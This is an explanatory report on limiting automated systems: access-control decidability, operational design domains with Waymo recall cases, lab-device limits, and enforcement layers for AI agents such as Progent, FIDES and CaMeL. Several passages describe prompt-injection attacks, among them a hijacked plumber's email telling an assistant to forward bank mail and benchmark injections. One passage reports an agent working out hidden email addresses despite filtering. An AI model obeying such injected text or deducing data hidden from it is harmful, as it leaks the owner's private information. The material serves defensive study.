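4. **The moves.** Each move of the machine is a command that deletes some of these rights and enters others. If the head reaches the end of the tape, a command creates a new subject.

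The right that represents the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. Mathematicians had already proved that no algorithm can predict whether every Turing machine will reach its final state, so none can predict every leak. The result holds even for some fixed sets of commands, if the starting matrix can vary.

This doesn't mean that every system is unsafe, or that nobody can prove a particular system safe. Harrison and colleagues say their result shouldn't discourage people who verify operating systems, who only have to study restricted or individual cases.

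### Restrictions that make the question answerable

One restricted case allows each command only a single basic operation. Harrison and colleagues proved that an algorithm can then always decide whether a right leaks. Commands can check that a right is present but not that it is absent, so deleting something never helps to cause a leak. A command also can't create an object and assign rights to it in one step, which makes a newly created object indistinguishable from others. The shortest route to a leak therefore needs only a limited number of steps. With *g* kinds of rights, *s* subjects and *o* objects, including the subjects themselves, at most this many commands come before the leak:

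g(s + 1)(o + 1) + 1

The small household matrix in the section on digital access has seven kinds of rights, four subjects and nine objects (counting the subjects themselves), so the limit is 7 × 5 × 10 + 1 = 351. Harrison and colleagues admit that this case is unrealistic. In their own example, even creating a file takes two operations, making the file and recording its owner.

The question also becomes decidable if no new subjects or objects can be created, because the matrix then has a finite number of possible states. But there may be far too many states to check in practice, so limiting a system's size doesn't guarantee that anyone can analyse it.

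The *take-grant model* restricts the commands themselves. It uses a graph much like the one in the section on digital access, with arrows for rights, and allows only four ways to change those rights:

- **Take.** A subject with the *take* right over another node can copy that node's rights.
- **Grant.** A subject with the *grant* right over another node can give it any of its own rights.
- **Create.** A subject can create a new node and have rights over it.
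- **Remove.** A subject can give up its rights over a node.

Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* explains that an algorithm can decide whether one node can obtain a right over another in time proportional to the size of the graph. This holds even if subjects can create any number of new nodes. The algorithm only has to look for certain kinds of path in the original graph, so it doesn't need to try every sequence of actions.

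Those paths can run in unexpected directions. Suppose the household assistant can take rights from the partner's assistant, but not the reverse. If both cooperate, the partner's assistant can still get access to the owner's mailbox. The partner's assistant creates a folder that can hold passwords, with the *take* and *grant* rights over it. The household assistant takes the *grant* right over the folder and uses that right to put its own mailbox access inside. The partner's assistant then takes that access from the folder. An assessor who followed the arrows only in their apparent direction would miss this route.

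Information can also spread without any new access rights being granted. Bishop adds four rules to cover this, including one in which a subject reads from one place and writes to another. The partner's assistant did this when it mentioned the hospital appointment, and a check that looked only for new rights would have found nothing wrong.

Bishop also describes restrictions that could apply to agents that start other agents. Safety is decidable in one class of systems where a new subject never has more rights than its creator and different types of subject cannot create each other in a loop. Under the second rule, a planning agent could start a search agent, but the search agent could not start a planning agent, either directly or through a third type. A platform that enforced both rules would lose some flexibility, but its developers could determine in advance how far access might spread.

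A doctoral thesis, *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, used an extended version of the take-grant model to look for weaknesses in an existing computer system and concluded that such analysis can work in practice. Restricting a system can thus reduce the damage it can do and make its remaining risks easier to calculate.

### How far the results apply to AI agents

These results carry over to AI agents better than one might expect, because they don't depend on predicting what a subject will do. The algorithms check whether any sequence of permitted actions leads to a leak. If none does, a language model choosing among those actions can't cause a leak either, however strange its choices.

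The comparison fits less well when the assessor has to decide whom to trust. Harrison and colleagues recommend removing reliable subjects from the matrix before looking for leaks. An assistant that can follow instructions in a stranger's email shouldn't count as reliable, even if its owner does. Files in the take-grant model are passive, whereas a file that contains a prompt injection can influence the agent that reads it. Bishop's test for theft determines whether someone can obtain a right without any original holder giving it away. An assistant misled by an email might give the right away, so the assessor should also use the broader test, which allows every subject to cooperate.

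In a home or an office, the immediate obstacle is usually drawing the graph correctly rather than undecidability. A household has a few dozen accounts and devices, and an ordinary computer could search a graph of them almost instantly. Bishop calls an abstract model *safe* if it allows no forbidden transfer, but calls a real system *secure* only if it also implements that model correctly. If the graph leaves out the accounts that the assistant could enter through an emailed sign-in link, the algorithm will wrongly classify them as unreachable.

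## Specifying where a vehicle or robot may operate

Engineers who build automated vehicles write down the conditions they designed each vehicle for, called its operational design domain (ODD), so that assessors have something definite to test. The ODD also separates the top two levels of driving automation in the SAE J3016 standard. A level 4 vehicle, such as a robotaxi, drives itself without a human backup only inside its ODD, while a level 5 vehicle has no such limit.

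ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, sorts operating conditions into three groups. *Scenery* covers roads, junctions and special zones such as school areas. *Environmental conditions* include weather, light and connectivity, and *dynamic elements* are other traffic and the vehicle's own movement.

### A specimen for a shuttle bus

Each entry in an operational design domain (ODD) needs an attribute and a permitted range that somebody can check. "Good weather" is too vague, because two engineers could disagree about whether drizzle counts. The example below is for a fictional driverless shuttle on a hospital campus.

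| Attribute | Permitted range | How the shuttle checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Road | The mapped 2 km loop, without snow or ice | Position on the map, road temperature |
| Speed | Up to 20 km/h | Wheel sensors |
| Rain | Up to 5 mm per hour | Rain sensor on the roof |
| Light | Daylight or working street lamps | Light sensor |
| Other traffic | Cars, cyclists and pedestrians, with at most 20 people within 15 metres | Cameras and laser scanner |
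| Connectivity | A link to a remote operator with a delay below 0.3 seconds | A test message every second |

The shuttle also needs rules for combinations of conditions. After dark, the rain limit drops to 2 mm per hour, and in any rain the speed limit drops to 12 km/h. Rain weakens the laser scanner's signal, and darkness weakens the cameras' images. Either sensor can make up for the other, but on a rainy night both might miss a pedestrian. Without the combination rules, the six ranges would let the shuttle drive at full speed through heavy rain at night.

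*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) calls the attributes of an operational design domain (ODD) and their ranges its *taxonomy*, and the relations between the attributes its *ontology*. One such relation is that an aircraft's safe landing speed depends on weather and visibility. The paper describes many ranges as fairly obvious, but the relations as often almost impossible to define in advance.

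### Checking the conditions during a journey

To enforce the written ODD, the shuttle's software has to repeat four steps throughout the journey:

1. **Measure.** The software reads the sensors and finds the shuttle's position on the map.
2. **Compare.** It checks each reading against its range and then checks the combination rules.
3. **Predict.** It estimates whether a condition will leave its range before the journey ends.
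4. **Respond.** If so, it slows down, changes the route, hands over control or stops.

Suppose the shuttle's rain sensor reads 3 mm per hour, the reading rises by 0.2 every minute, and the true rainfall can be 20% higher than the reading. To stay within a limit of 5 mm per hour, the software has to treat a reading of 5 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 4.2 as the limit. The reading will get there in about six minutes, rather than the ten it would take to reach 5. A bus stop eight minutes away is therefore too far, and the shuttle should let its passengers out at an earlier one.

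Under J3016, a level 3 car may ask a person in the driver's seat to take over. That works when the car can predict where it will leave its permitted operating area, such as at the end of a motorway. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 280 metres while a driver takes ten seconds to look up and take control. If the car first detects a row of traffic cones 150 metres ahead, it has to respond without the driver.

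The shuttle has no driver, so it must bring itself to what J3016 calls a *minimal risk condition*, usually a stop in a place where a crash is unlikely. It often has to do this outside its ODD. If a cloudburst raises the rainfall from 3 to 9 mm per hour in a few seconds, the shuttle still has to reach the kerb through rain that its ODD excludes. Engineers therefore have to test the stopping manoeuvre in worse conditions than those they use to test ordinary driving. They also have to choose where the shuttle may stop, since stopping on a level crossing or in a flooded underpass would be worse than driving on.

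Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that a narrow ODD reduces what engineers have to demonstrate about driving, but they also need good evidence that the vehicle recognizes accurately enough whether it is inside the ODD. This is easy for attributes such as speed, which a wheel sensor measures directly, but harder for attributes such as the depth of a puddle, because a camera sees only the surface.

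An ODD can also omit an attribute altogether, as the specimen does with fire hoses lying across the road. If the software permits everything the ODD omits, the shuttle may drive over a hose, but if it excludes everything omitted, a plastic bag could end the journey. Whoever writes an ODD must choose one of these defaults and still try to anticipate hazards such as the hose.

### How robotaxi companies set their limits

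Regulations that California adopted in 2018 required companies applying to deploy driverless cars to state the cars' operational design domain and certify that the cars could not drive themselves outside it. A company can use a map to keep its cars within a county, but to prevent them from driving themselves in fog or ice, it also needs cars that can detect those conditions or a way to keep the cars off the road when fog or ice is likely.

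Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses both maps and weather controls to limit where its cars operate. The Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reported in May that Waymo operated in ten major cities and provided more than half a million trips a week. Because Waymo owns its cars, it can change the limits for the whole fleet at once.

It did so on 20 April 2026, after an empty robotaxi reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo described the event in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but kept going. According to The Washington Times (2026), the flood in San Antonio swept the car away, but nobody was hurt.

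The car's sensors had detected the hazard, so better detection alone wouldn't have prevented the accident. The software also had to treat possible deep water as a reason to stop. On the same day, before it had a software remedy, Waymo narrowed the "approved scope of operation", in the filing's words, for all 3,791 affected vehicles. It changed their maps and added weather controls to keep them off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely.

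These restrictions depend on conditions that a company can look up, rather than on the depth of the water, which is hard to measure. As a result, they close some roads that are passable, and they wouldn't help if a water main burst on a dry day.

### Robotaxis in closed freeway lanes

Waymo had more trouble with roadworks. Its filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 events in which its cars entered freeway construction zones, and mentions others:

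| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones |
| 20 April | Waymo's field safety committee began reviewing these events and then restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
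| 19 May | Waymo restricted freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Its safety board decided on a recall |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updated the software on all driverless vehicles and resumed freeway trips on 25 June |

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo says that in the Bay Area events, the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

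These causes need different remedies. If a car doesn't recognize a closed lane, its ODD check is faulty, but if it recognizes the lane and enters anyway to avoid something else, the fault is in how it orders its priorities. Li and colleagues recommend that regulators require a clear hierarchy of driving principles, because a safe driver sometimes has to break a rule, such as by crossing a double yellow line to avoid a hazard. This is sensible, but the Bay Area events suggest how such a hierarchy can go wrong. Software that ranks cones too low may treat a closed lane as an empty escape route.

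Waymo's remedy addressed both causes. The new software recognizes construction zones better, gives them more weight against other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. Waymo also improved how it identifies planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that enters one. But data about planned works can't cover every closure, because a crew may put out cones early or after an accident.

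Five of the Phoenix events happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. Cars with the same software may repeat one mistake at the same roadworks until somebody intervenes, whereas human drivers make different mistakes there. The filing doesn't give the number of separate closures involved, but the clustering makes it unwise to assume, as the rule of three does, that the events are independent.

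The problem continued after the June remedy. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the United States and filed two more recalls on 19 November. One concerned unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed freeway lane and continue along it. Waymo was still working on that remedy when it announced the recall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet.

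Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events in the November recall, so crash statistics would not include them. The company claims, based on its own data from 170 million miles, that its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. Even if that is true, it does not measure how often the cars leave their permitted conditions.

The other November recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. An earlier filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes a similar failure with school buses. Cars that had stopped for a bus's flashing red lights could set off again while the lights were still flashing. In both cases, the software needed a better rule for when a stop should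 end, since an officer's signal, for example, may still apply after a lorry hides the officer from the car.

Waymo can't easily avoid these situations by limiting where its cars drive, because school buses and traffic police appear on ordinary city streets. It updated its software to handle school buses in late 2025, but The Straits Times reports that most of the violations occurred after the company said the fix was in place. NHTSA has since opened an inquiry covering nearly 3,000 vehicles to find out whether the update failed.

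### Micro-domains

When Waymo's updated software detects a possible construction zone, the car slows down but keeps driving. What the car may do therefore varies with local conditions, rather than being limited to normal driving or a stop. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a more formal version of this idea that uses *micro-ODDs*, small sets of conditions that each have their own safety mechanism.

In this design, AI handles the ordinary driving, and a simple *backup guard* serves the same purpose as the household robot's bumper switch. A single guard used in every situation may brake too often or too late. In dense traffic, a forward-looking radar connected to the emergency brake may work well. On a highway, the guard must detect hazards further ahead, so cameras that control the car's speed would work better. A detector identifies the current micro-ODD and switches on the matching guard.

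The hospital shuttle could use three:

| Micro-domain | Maximum speed | Extra rule |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet service road | 20 km/h | None |
| Main entrance | 8 km/h | Stop if anyone is within 2 metres of the path |
| Ambulance crossing | 5 km/h | Wait until the crossing is clear in both directions |

This is less wasteful than applying the entrance's speed limit to the whole loop. It also lets engineers test each guard against a short list of hazards. But a detector error can now switch on a guard that doesn't suit the situation. If the shuttle mistakes the main entrance for the service road, its rules would allow it to drive through a crowd at 20 km/h.

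Bloomfield and Rushby think the detector's task looks fairly simple, and perhaps possible without AI. The shuttle could rely mostly on a map. Temporary conditions may be harder to detect, since a failure to recognize the construction zone may have contributed to Waymo's recalls. A cautious design would apply the strictest rules that fit the evidence. If the shuttle's map and cameras indicated different locations, it would drive at 5 km/h and wait at anything that might be a crossing.

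The proposal is an argument about system design and includes no driving experiment. It doesn't establish how many micro-domains a city would need or how often the detector would choose the wrong one.

### Deriving a domain from recorded data

Experts may overlook a relation between two attributes that is clearly visible in records of past operation. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center developed a method for deriving an ODD from such records. Each recorded condition becomes an *anchor point*. The method gives any new condition an *affinity* between 0 and 1, which measures how well the anchor points support it.

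With only one attribute, such as rain, the affinity that an anchor point *xᵢ* gives to a condition *x* is:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2σᵢ²)

The result is 1 at the anchor point and falls towards 0 on either side, in the shape of a bell. The width σᵢ depends on how close the neighbouring anchor points are. An isolated record gets a narrow bell, so one unusual day has little influence. The method combines all the bells as follows:

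α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

A condition belongs to the ODD if its affinity reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose the shuttle has driven in rain of 2 and 3 mm per hour, the bell curve around each of these anchor points has a width of 0.5, and the threshold is 0.6. Rain of 2.5 mm per hour gets an affinity of 0.61 from each anchor point, for a combined affinity of 1 − 0.39² ≈ 0.85, so it is inside the ODD. Rain of 4 mm per hour has a combined affinity of about 0.14, so it is outside.

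The records may also include conditions that people have marked as outside the ODD. If the shuttle once failed to detect a pedestrian in rain of 3.5 mm, its engineers could mark that condition. The affinity there was 0.61, just inside the threshold. The method would shrink the bell that contributes most, here the one at 3 mm, until the affinity at 3.5 mm fell below a set maximum, such as 0.05. Because the same bell supported the affinity at 2.5 mm, that would drop too, from 0.85 to about 0.6, even though the shuttle had no trouble in that condition.

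To choose the threshold, the engineers set aside some of the records and decide what share of valid conditions they are willing to reject by mistake. If that limit is 10%, the method sets the threshold so that about 90% of the reserved records pass.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two experimental parts of a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres. They already knew the correct ODD, so they could compare the derived one with it. They drew a million test conditions for each part, half spread evenly over ranges slightly wider than those permitted and half close to recorded conditions.

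| | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor points | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Threshold for a 10% limit | 0.9923 | 0.9861 |
| Accepted conditions that were truly inside (precision) | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Conditions truly inside that the method accepted (recall) | 59.2% | 46.1% |

The derived operational design domain (ODD) almost never accepted a condition it should have rejected. Accepting everything would have done worse, since it would have been right for only 78.9% of the vertical conditions and 73.8% of the horizontal ones. But the derived ODD rejected more than half of the valid horizontal conditions, far above the 10% limit. That limit applies only to new conditions that resemble the records, which didn't cover large parts of the true ODD. An aircraft that used this boundary would often raise an alarm in conditions its designers had approved.

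The researchers also compared their method with a *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the recorded points. They cut a region out of the vertical data and tested points from that region. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of them, because it fills any gap between records. The affinity method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% after the researchers gave it examples from the region, labeled as outside.

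Christensen and colleagues state that their method finds where records are dense, not where operation is safe. Unsafe conditions in the records stay inside the ODD unless somebody marks them, and unsafe conditions that nobody recorded may also end up inside. For example, if a Waymo car drives through a closed lane in a construction zone without hitting anything, its record looks like a normal trip. If nobody marks such trips, an ODD derived from the records could come to include the closed lanes, and each repeat of the mistake would add support for including them.

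The tests drew their conditions from the same source as the anchor points, so they don't show what happens when traffic or weather changes after the records end. The researchers also didn't test the effect of wrongly marked records. They present the derived ODD as one piece of evidence to use alongside expert judgement. The method could help experts find gaps in their specification. For example, if the shuttle's records contained many wet evenings with a full car park and the written ODD had no rule for that combination, the engineers would know to examine it.

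Affinity is also useful during a journey because it changes gradually. A falling value could give a remote operator early warning that the vehicle is approaching the threshold, although the warning would be only as reliable as the sensors that measure the conditions.

### Other robots and laboratory devices

The same kind of specification suits robots that don't use roads. For the household robot, it might permit hard floors, short carpets and thresholds up to 2 cm high, require enough light for the camera, and exclude stairs and wet floors. It should also cover pets, since a new puppy changes the robot's surroundings even if its settings stay the same. Li and colleagues note that warehouse robots face shifting stock, unexpected obstructions and people at work. But a warehouse operator can close an aisle or mark a walkway to keep conditions within the ODD, which a robotaxi company can't do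 on a public street.

An AI agent that operates laboratory equipment needs limits for each device. In 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a shared specification for connecting agents to microscopes, robotic arms and other machines. Anthropic developed the standard with the Janelia Research Campus, a biology research centre, and offered it first to laboratories and manufacturers.

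An agent connects to a device through a *driver*, software that translates between a computer and the device. The agent can then use simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature". People who know the device describe it in ordinary language, including facts that may not be in its code, such as the weight of a robot arm. An agent can also interview them and write the description. The driver uses this information to produce a reference file listing what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits the system will enforce. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives a robot arm's speed and angles as examples of such limits.

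An invented heating plate illustrates how the file could work:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Can measure | Plate temperature |
| Can adjust | Target temperature |
| Enforced limit | No target above 95 °C |

If an agent requests 120 °C, software that enforces the limit should reject the request, whatever the agent's reasoning. But Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how the enforcement works, so it is unclear whether an agent with another route to the device could bypass it.

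The file also resembles only part of an ODD, because it describes the device, while many hazards depend on what surrounds it. A temperature of 95 °C is fine for a beaker of water but dangerous for one of ethanol, which boils at about 78 °C. Two robot arms can each stay within their permitted angles and still collide. A laboratory would need combination rules like the shuttle's, covering materials and other machines as well as each device's settings.

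These rules matter more when a system acts quickly. For long or fast tasks, an agent can write a program that chains commands for one or more devices and runs without further reasoning by the model. During Anthropic's tests, Claude adjusted a laser, watched the effect through a camera and then wrote a script that aligned the beam with a single command. Such a script is more predictable than a model that decides each step as it goes. But if someone later moves a mirror, the script may keep acting on the old arrangement unless it checks for the change.

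Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. At the biotechnology company Genentech, researchers had to help Claude recognize that foam in protein samples was causing errors it had attributed to software bugs. A temperature limit wouldn't reveal this problem, since every instrument could be working within its permitted range. If foam can spoil the measurements, the specification needs to include foam and the laboratory needs a way to detect it.

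## Specifying and enforcing what a software agent may reach

An operational design domain limits a vehicle by road, weather and light. A software agent's limits have to describe tool calls and data instead, in terms that a program can check. A program cannot check the rule "Use the mailbox only when necessary", because it cannot determine what is necessary.

### What a policy has to state

According to Surapani and colleagues, whether a tool call should go ahead depends on whose authority the agent is using, for which task, on which service and under what constraints. A usable policy therefore names the tool, the permitted *arguments* (the values an agent passes to a tool, such as a recipient), the data, the task, an expiry time and the person who may widen the policy.

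Suppose the household assistant's owner types, "Arrange a time with the plumber", whose address is in the owner's contacts. The policy for this task might be:

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Task | Arrange the plumber's visit |
| Search mail | Only messages from the plumber's address |
| Read calendar | Only the next 14 days, and only free and busy hours |
| Send mail | Only to the plumber's address |
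| Data that may go out | Possible times and the home address |
| All other tools | Refused |
| Expiry | When the plumber confirms, or after 48 hours |
| Who may widen it | The owner, in the phone app |

The plumber offers Tuesday at ten. The assistant finds that hour free and calls the mail tool with the plumber's address and the text "Tuesday at ten suits us". The enforcing software finds the rule for the tool, checks that the recipient matches it, confirms that the policy is still in force, and passes the call to the mail tool.

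A criminal takes over the plumber's account and sends a message telling the assistant to forward the bank's latest email to another address. If the model obeys, its search for the bank's email fails because the sender doesn't match, and a call to send mail to the new address would fail too. The software can block both calls without recognizing the message as an attack.

A harder case is a reply to the plumber that says, "Thursday is impossible because of a hospital appointment", when the assistant learned of the appointment earlier in the conversation. The tool, recipient and time are all permitted, so only the entry on data excludes this reply. A program that compares arguments with rules can't enforce that entry because it can't trace where a sentence came from.

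Zhou and Zhang point out that delayed work can outlast its permission. For example, the owner may withdraw approval while a message is still waiting in a queue. The software should therefore check the policy again when it sends the message.

### Rules checked on every tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

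Writing such a list by hand for every request would take too long, so a language model drafts it. Progent works as follows:

1. **Draft.** The model reads the owner's request and the list of tools, and writes the first policy before it has seen any outside content.
2. **Check.** Ordinary software compares each tool call with the policy. If it blocks a call, it tells the agent why, so the agent can continue another way.
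3. **Propose.** After a tool returns something relevant, the model may propose a new policy.
4. **Compare.** A *solver*, a program that determines whether logical conditions can hold together, checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one didn't.
5. **Apply or ask.** Progent applies a narrower policy automatically. A wider one needs approval.

If A(P) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy P′ counts as narrower or equal when:

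A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Changing "send mail to anyone at the plumbing firm" to "send mail to the plumber" passes this test, but adding access to the front door does not. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can only shrink, even if an attacker's text completely misleads the model that drafts the policy.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tools. In the benchmark, attackers place instructions in the data that the tools return. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which also drafted the policies.

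| Setting on AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates on, every widening approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A careful person reviews the first policy and every widening | 0% |

The third row simulates an owner who approves everything, so the guarantee that permissions only shrink offered no protection there. Attacks mostly failed because the drafting model seldom proposed the rules that attackers needed. Shi and colleagues tried adding text that instructed this model to allow every tool, but it raised the attack success rate only marginally.

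On another benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it on both benchmarks. The absolute reduction is smaller for models that already resist attacks. When the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

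Progent assumes that the owner's request is honest and that every action with outside effects goes through a tool it can check. It can't stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task needs. Progent's evaluation excluded two AgentDojo attacks of this kind, which try to get a travel-booking agent to book a different but real hotel. Progent also doesn't check the agent's written answers.

Progent's weakest point may be the way it updates its policy. If the owner hadn't saved the plumber's address, the assistant would have to take it from an email, and Progent would ask the owner to approve sending mail there. It would make the same request if the address belonged to an impostor. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also warns that hostile text in a tool's results may cause the update mechanism to relax a restriction, and that people make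 errors when they write policies by hand.

### Labels that follow the data

To stop the sentence about the hospital, the software has to track where information came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that does this by attaching two labels to every piece of data. One label lists who may read the data, and the other records whether its source is trusted.

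When the agent combines data, the software combines the labels. If the owner and the partner may both read the calendar, but only the owner may read the bank's mail, then a summary of both has these permitted readers:

{owner, partner} ∩ {owner} = {owner}

A single untrusted ingredient makes the whole result untrusted. Before each tool call, FIDES can then enforce two rules:

- **Trusted decisions.** The agent may take a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced the choice.
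- **Permitted readers.** The agent may send information only if every recipient is among its permitted readers.

The second rule would block the message about the hospital, because the plumber isn't among the appointment's readers. The first rule would block much more, because once a stranger's email enters the model's context, everything the model decides afterwards counts as untrusted. The assistant could read the plumber's message but not answer it.

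FIDES reduces this problem by hiding data from the model that plans the work. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to summarize the three latest emails and send the summary to the partner:

1. **Store.** The mail tool fetches the emails. FIDES stores their text under a name, such as "emails 1", and shows the planning model only the name.
2. **Process separately.** The planning model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarize "emails 1". FIDES stores the result as "summary 1".
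3. **Send.** The planning model calls the mail tool with the partner's address and "summary 1". FIDES inserts the text only at this point.

An instruction hidden in an email might spoil the summary, but it can't change the recipient, because the planning model never receives the email's text. The policy has to allow untrusted text in the message while requiring a trusted recipient. The rule on permitted readers still applies, so if only the owner may read the email, the rule would block sending the summary to the partner.

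Some tasks can't be done this way. If the owner asks the assistant to do whatever is on today's to-do list, the next step depends on the list's contents. FIDES lets the second model answer questions about such contents in a restricted form, such as yes or no. An answer to "Is Thursday free?" carries at most one bit, so a policy might allow it to influence an email or even to leave the household. The policy should also limit the number of questions, since 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities.

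FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo when it had suitable policies, but without policy checks, practical attacks succeeded against every planner design in the study, including FIDES. With enforcement on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. With enforcement off, the extra steps FIDES takes to hide data reduced task completion by 6.3%. Hiding data helps when rules are strict because it lets the agent finish tasks that those rules would otherwise block. These figures can't be used to rank FIDES against Progent, even though both were tested on AgentDojo, because the policies differed and Progent's test left out some attacks.

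The guarantee depends on correct labels, so somebody has to decide, for instance, whether a calendar invitation from a colleague is trusted. FIDES tracks the data an agent sends, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour. If the assistant writes to the plumber only on days when the partner has no hospital appointment, the plumber could learn something from the days without a message. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding nearly all outward actions once the agent had read anything confidential.

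CaMeL, a related design that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, derives a plan from the user's request before untrusted data can affect the order of steps. The plan is a short program in a restricted version of Python. As it runs, CaMeL checks where each value came from before allowing a tool call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than several simpler defences, including removing unneeded tools and repeating the user's request after each result, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), some features of Python make it hard to prove how information will flow through a plan, and a smaller language built for the purpose would help.

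### A ceiling that only the data's owner can raise

Progent and FIDES leave open who writes the policy. The person who sets up an agent often doesn't own the data it uses. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) separates the two roles in a design called Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement. The data's owner sets the maximum permissions for any agent, and a policy for a particular agent can only reduce them.

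In the household, the partner owns the photo archive. The partner's policy could let agents read the shared albums without the location data in each picture. The assistant's owner could narrow this to one album but couldn't add the private albums or restore the locations. In symbols, the limit on each call is:

allowed(partner's policy with assistant's policy) ⊆ allowed(partner's policy)

The login limits the assistant as well, so a generous policy can't give it more than its credentials permit.

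The enforcing software handles each exchange in five steps:

1. **Identify the agent.** The platform supplies the agent's identity separately from the call, so the agent can't claim to be another one.
2. **Translate the call.** A connector converts the call into terms that the policy uses, such as "list" and "photo".
3. **Decide.** The software refuses the call, holds it for a decision by someone outside the agent, or permits it.
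4. **Narrow the request.** It can add a filter or lower the number of records before the archive receives the request.
5. **Filter the response.** It removes forbidden records and fields, and masks sensitive text, before anything reaches the model.

Millstone and colleagues tested a simplified version with 71 tasks on imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work and support requests. They ran 3,621 trials using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Some agents received no rules about data, some received six rules in their prompt, and some received the same prompt plus outside enforcement.

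| Outcome | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Prompt and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any recorded security failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data entered the model's context | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Requested task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Task completed usefully and safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

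The first row measures security failures across all kinds of tasks, not only attacks. In 20 of the tasks, another model pressed the agent over several turns to break the rules. These attacks caused a failure in 74.9% of completed runs with the prompt alone and in 0.9% with enforcement added.

Some scenarios had more variants than others. When the researchers weighted each scenario equally, enforcement reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9), a more cautious estimate than the 57-point difference in the table.

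The fall in fulfilled tasks partly reflects the scoring, which counted 12 of the 71 tasks as unfulfilled because the policy was meant to refuse ten and hold two. Agents fulfilled about 73% of the 59 tasks that the policy allowed: 90.0% of the five that passed unchanged and 71.7% of the 54 that the software narrowed. The test concentrated on requests that call for intervention, so it doesn't show how often enforcement would obstruct ordinary work.

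The researchers work for Redpanda Data, which runs a commercial version of the system. Independent tests on live services would make the result more convincing. The design assumes that every call passes through the enforcing software, that the connector translates it correctly, and that the owner has chosen a sensible ceiling.

Removing a value doesn't always keep it secret. In four of 1,065 trials with full enforcement, the agent worked out a hidden email address from a person's name and the usual form of the company's addresses. In another trial, the agent couldn't see the addresses but could still search by them, so it tried increasingly specific searches and learned something from the number of matches. The partner's archive would have the same weakness if the assistant couldn't see where a photo was taken but could ask how many photos came from a particular hospital.

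### Sandboxes and lists of permitted addresses

The previous three designs check what an agent asks a tool to do, but they may miss what the tool does afterwards. An agent might ask a photo-renaming program only to rename a file, and the program might also open the owner's saved passwords. A sandbox limits what the program itself can do.

For the renaming program, the sandbox rules could be short:

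| Resource | Permitted |
|---|---|
| Files it can read | The photo folder and its own program files |
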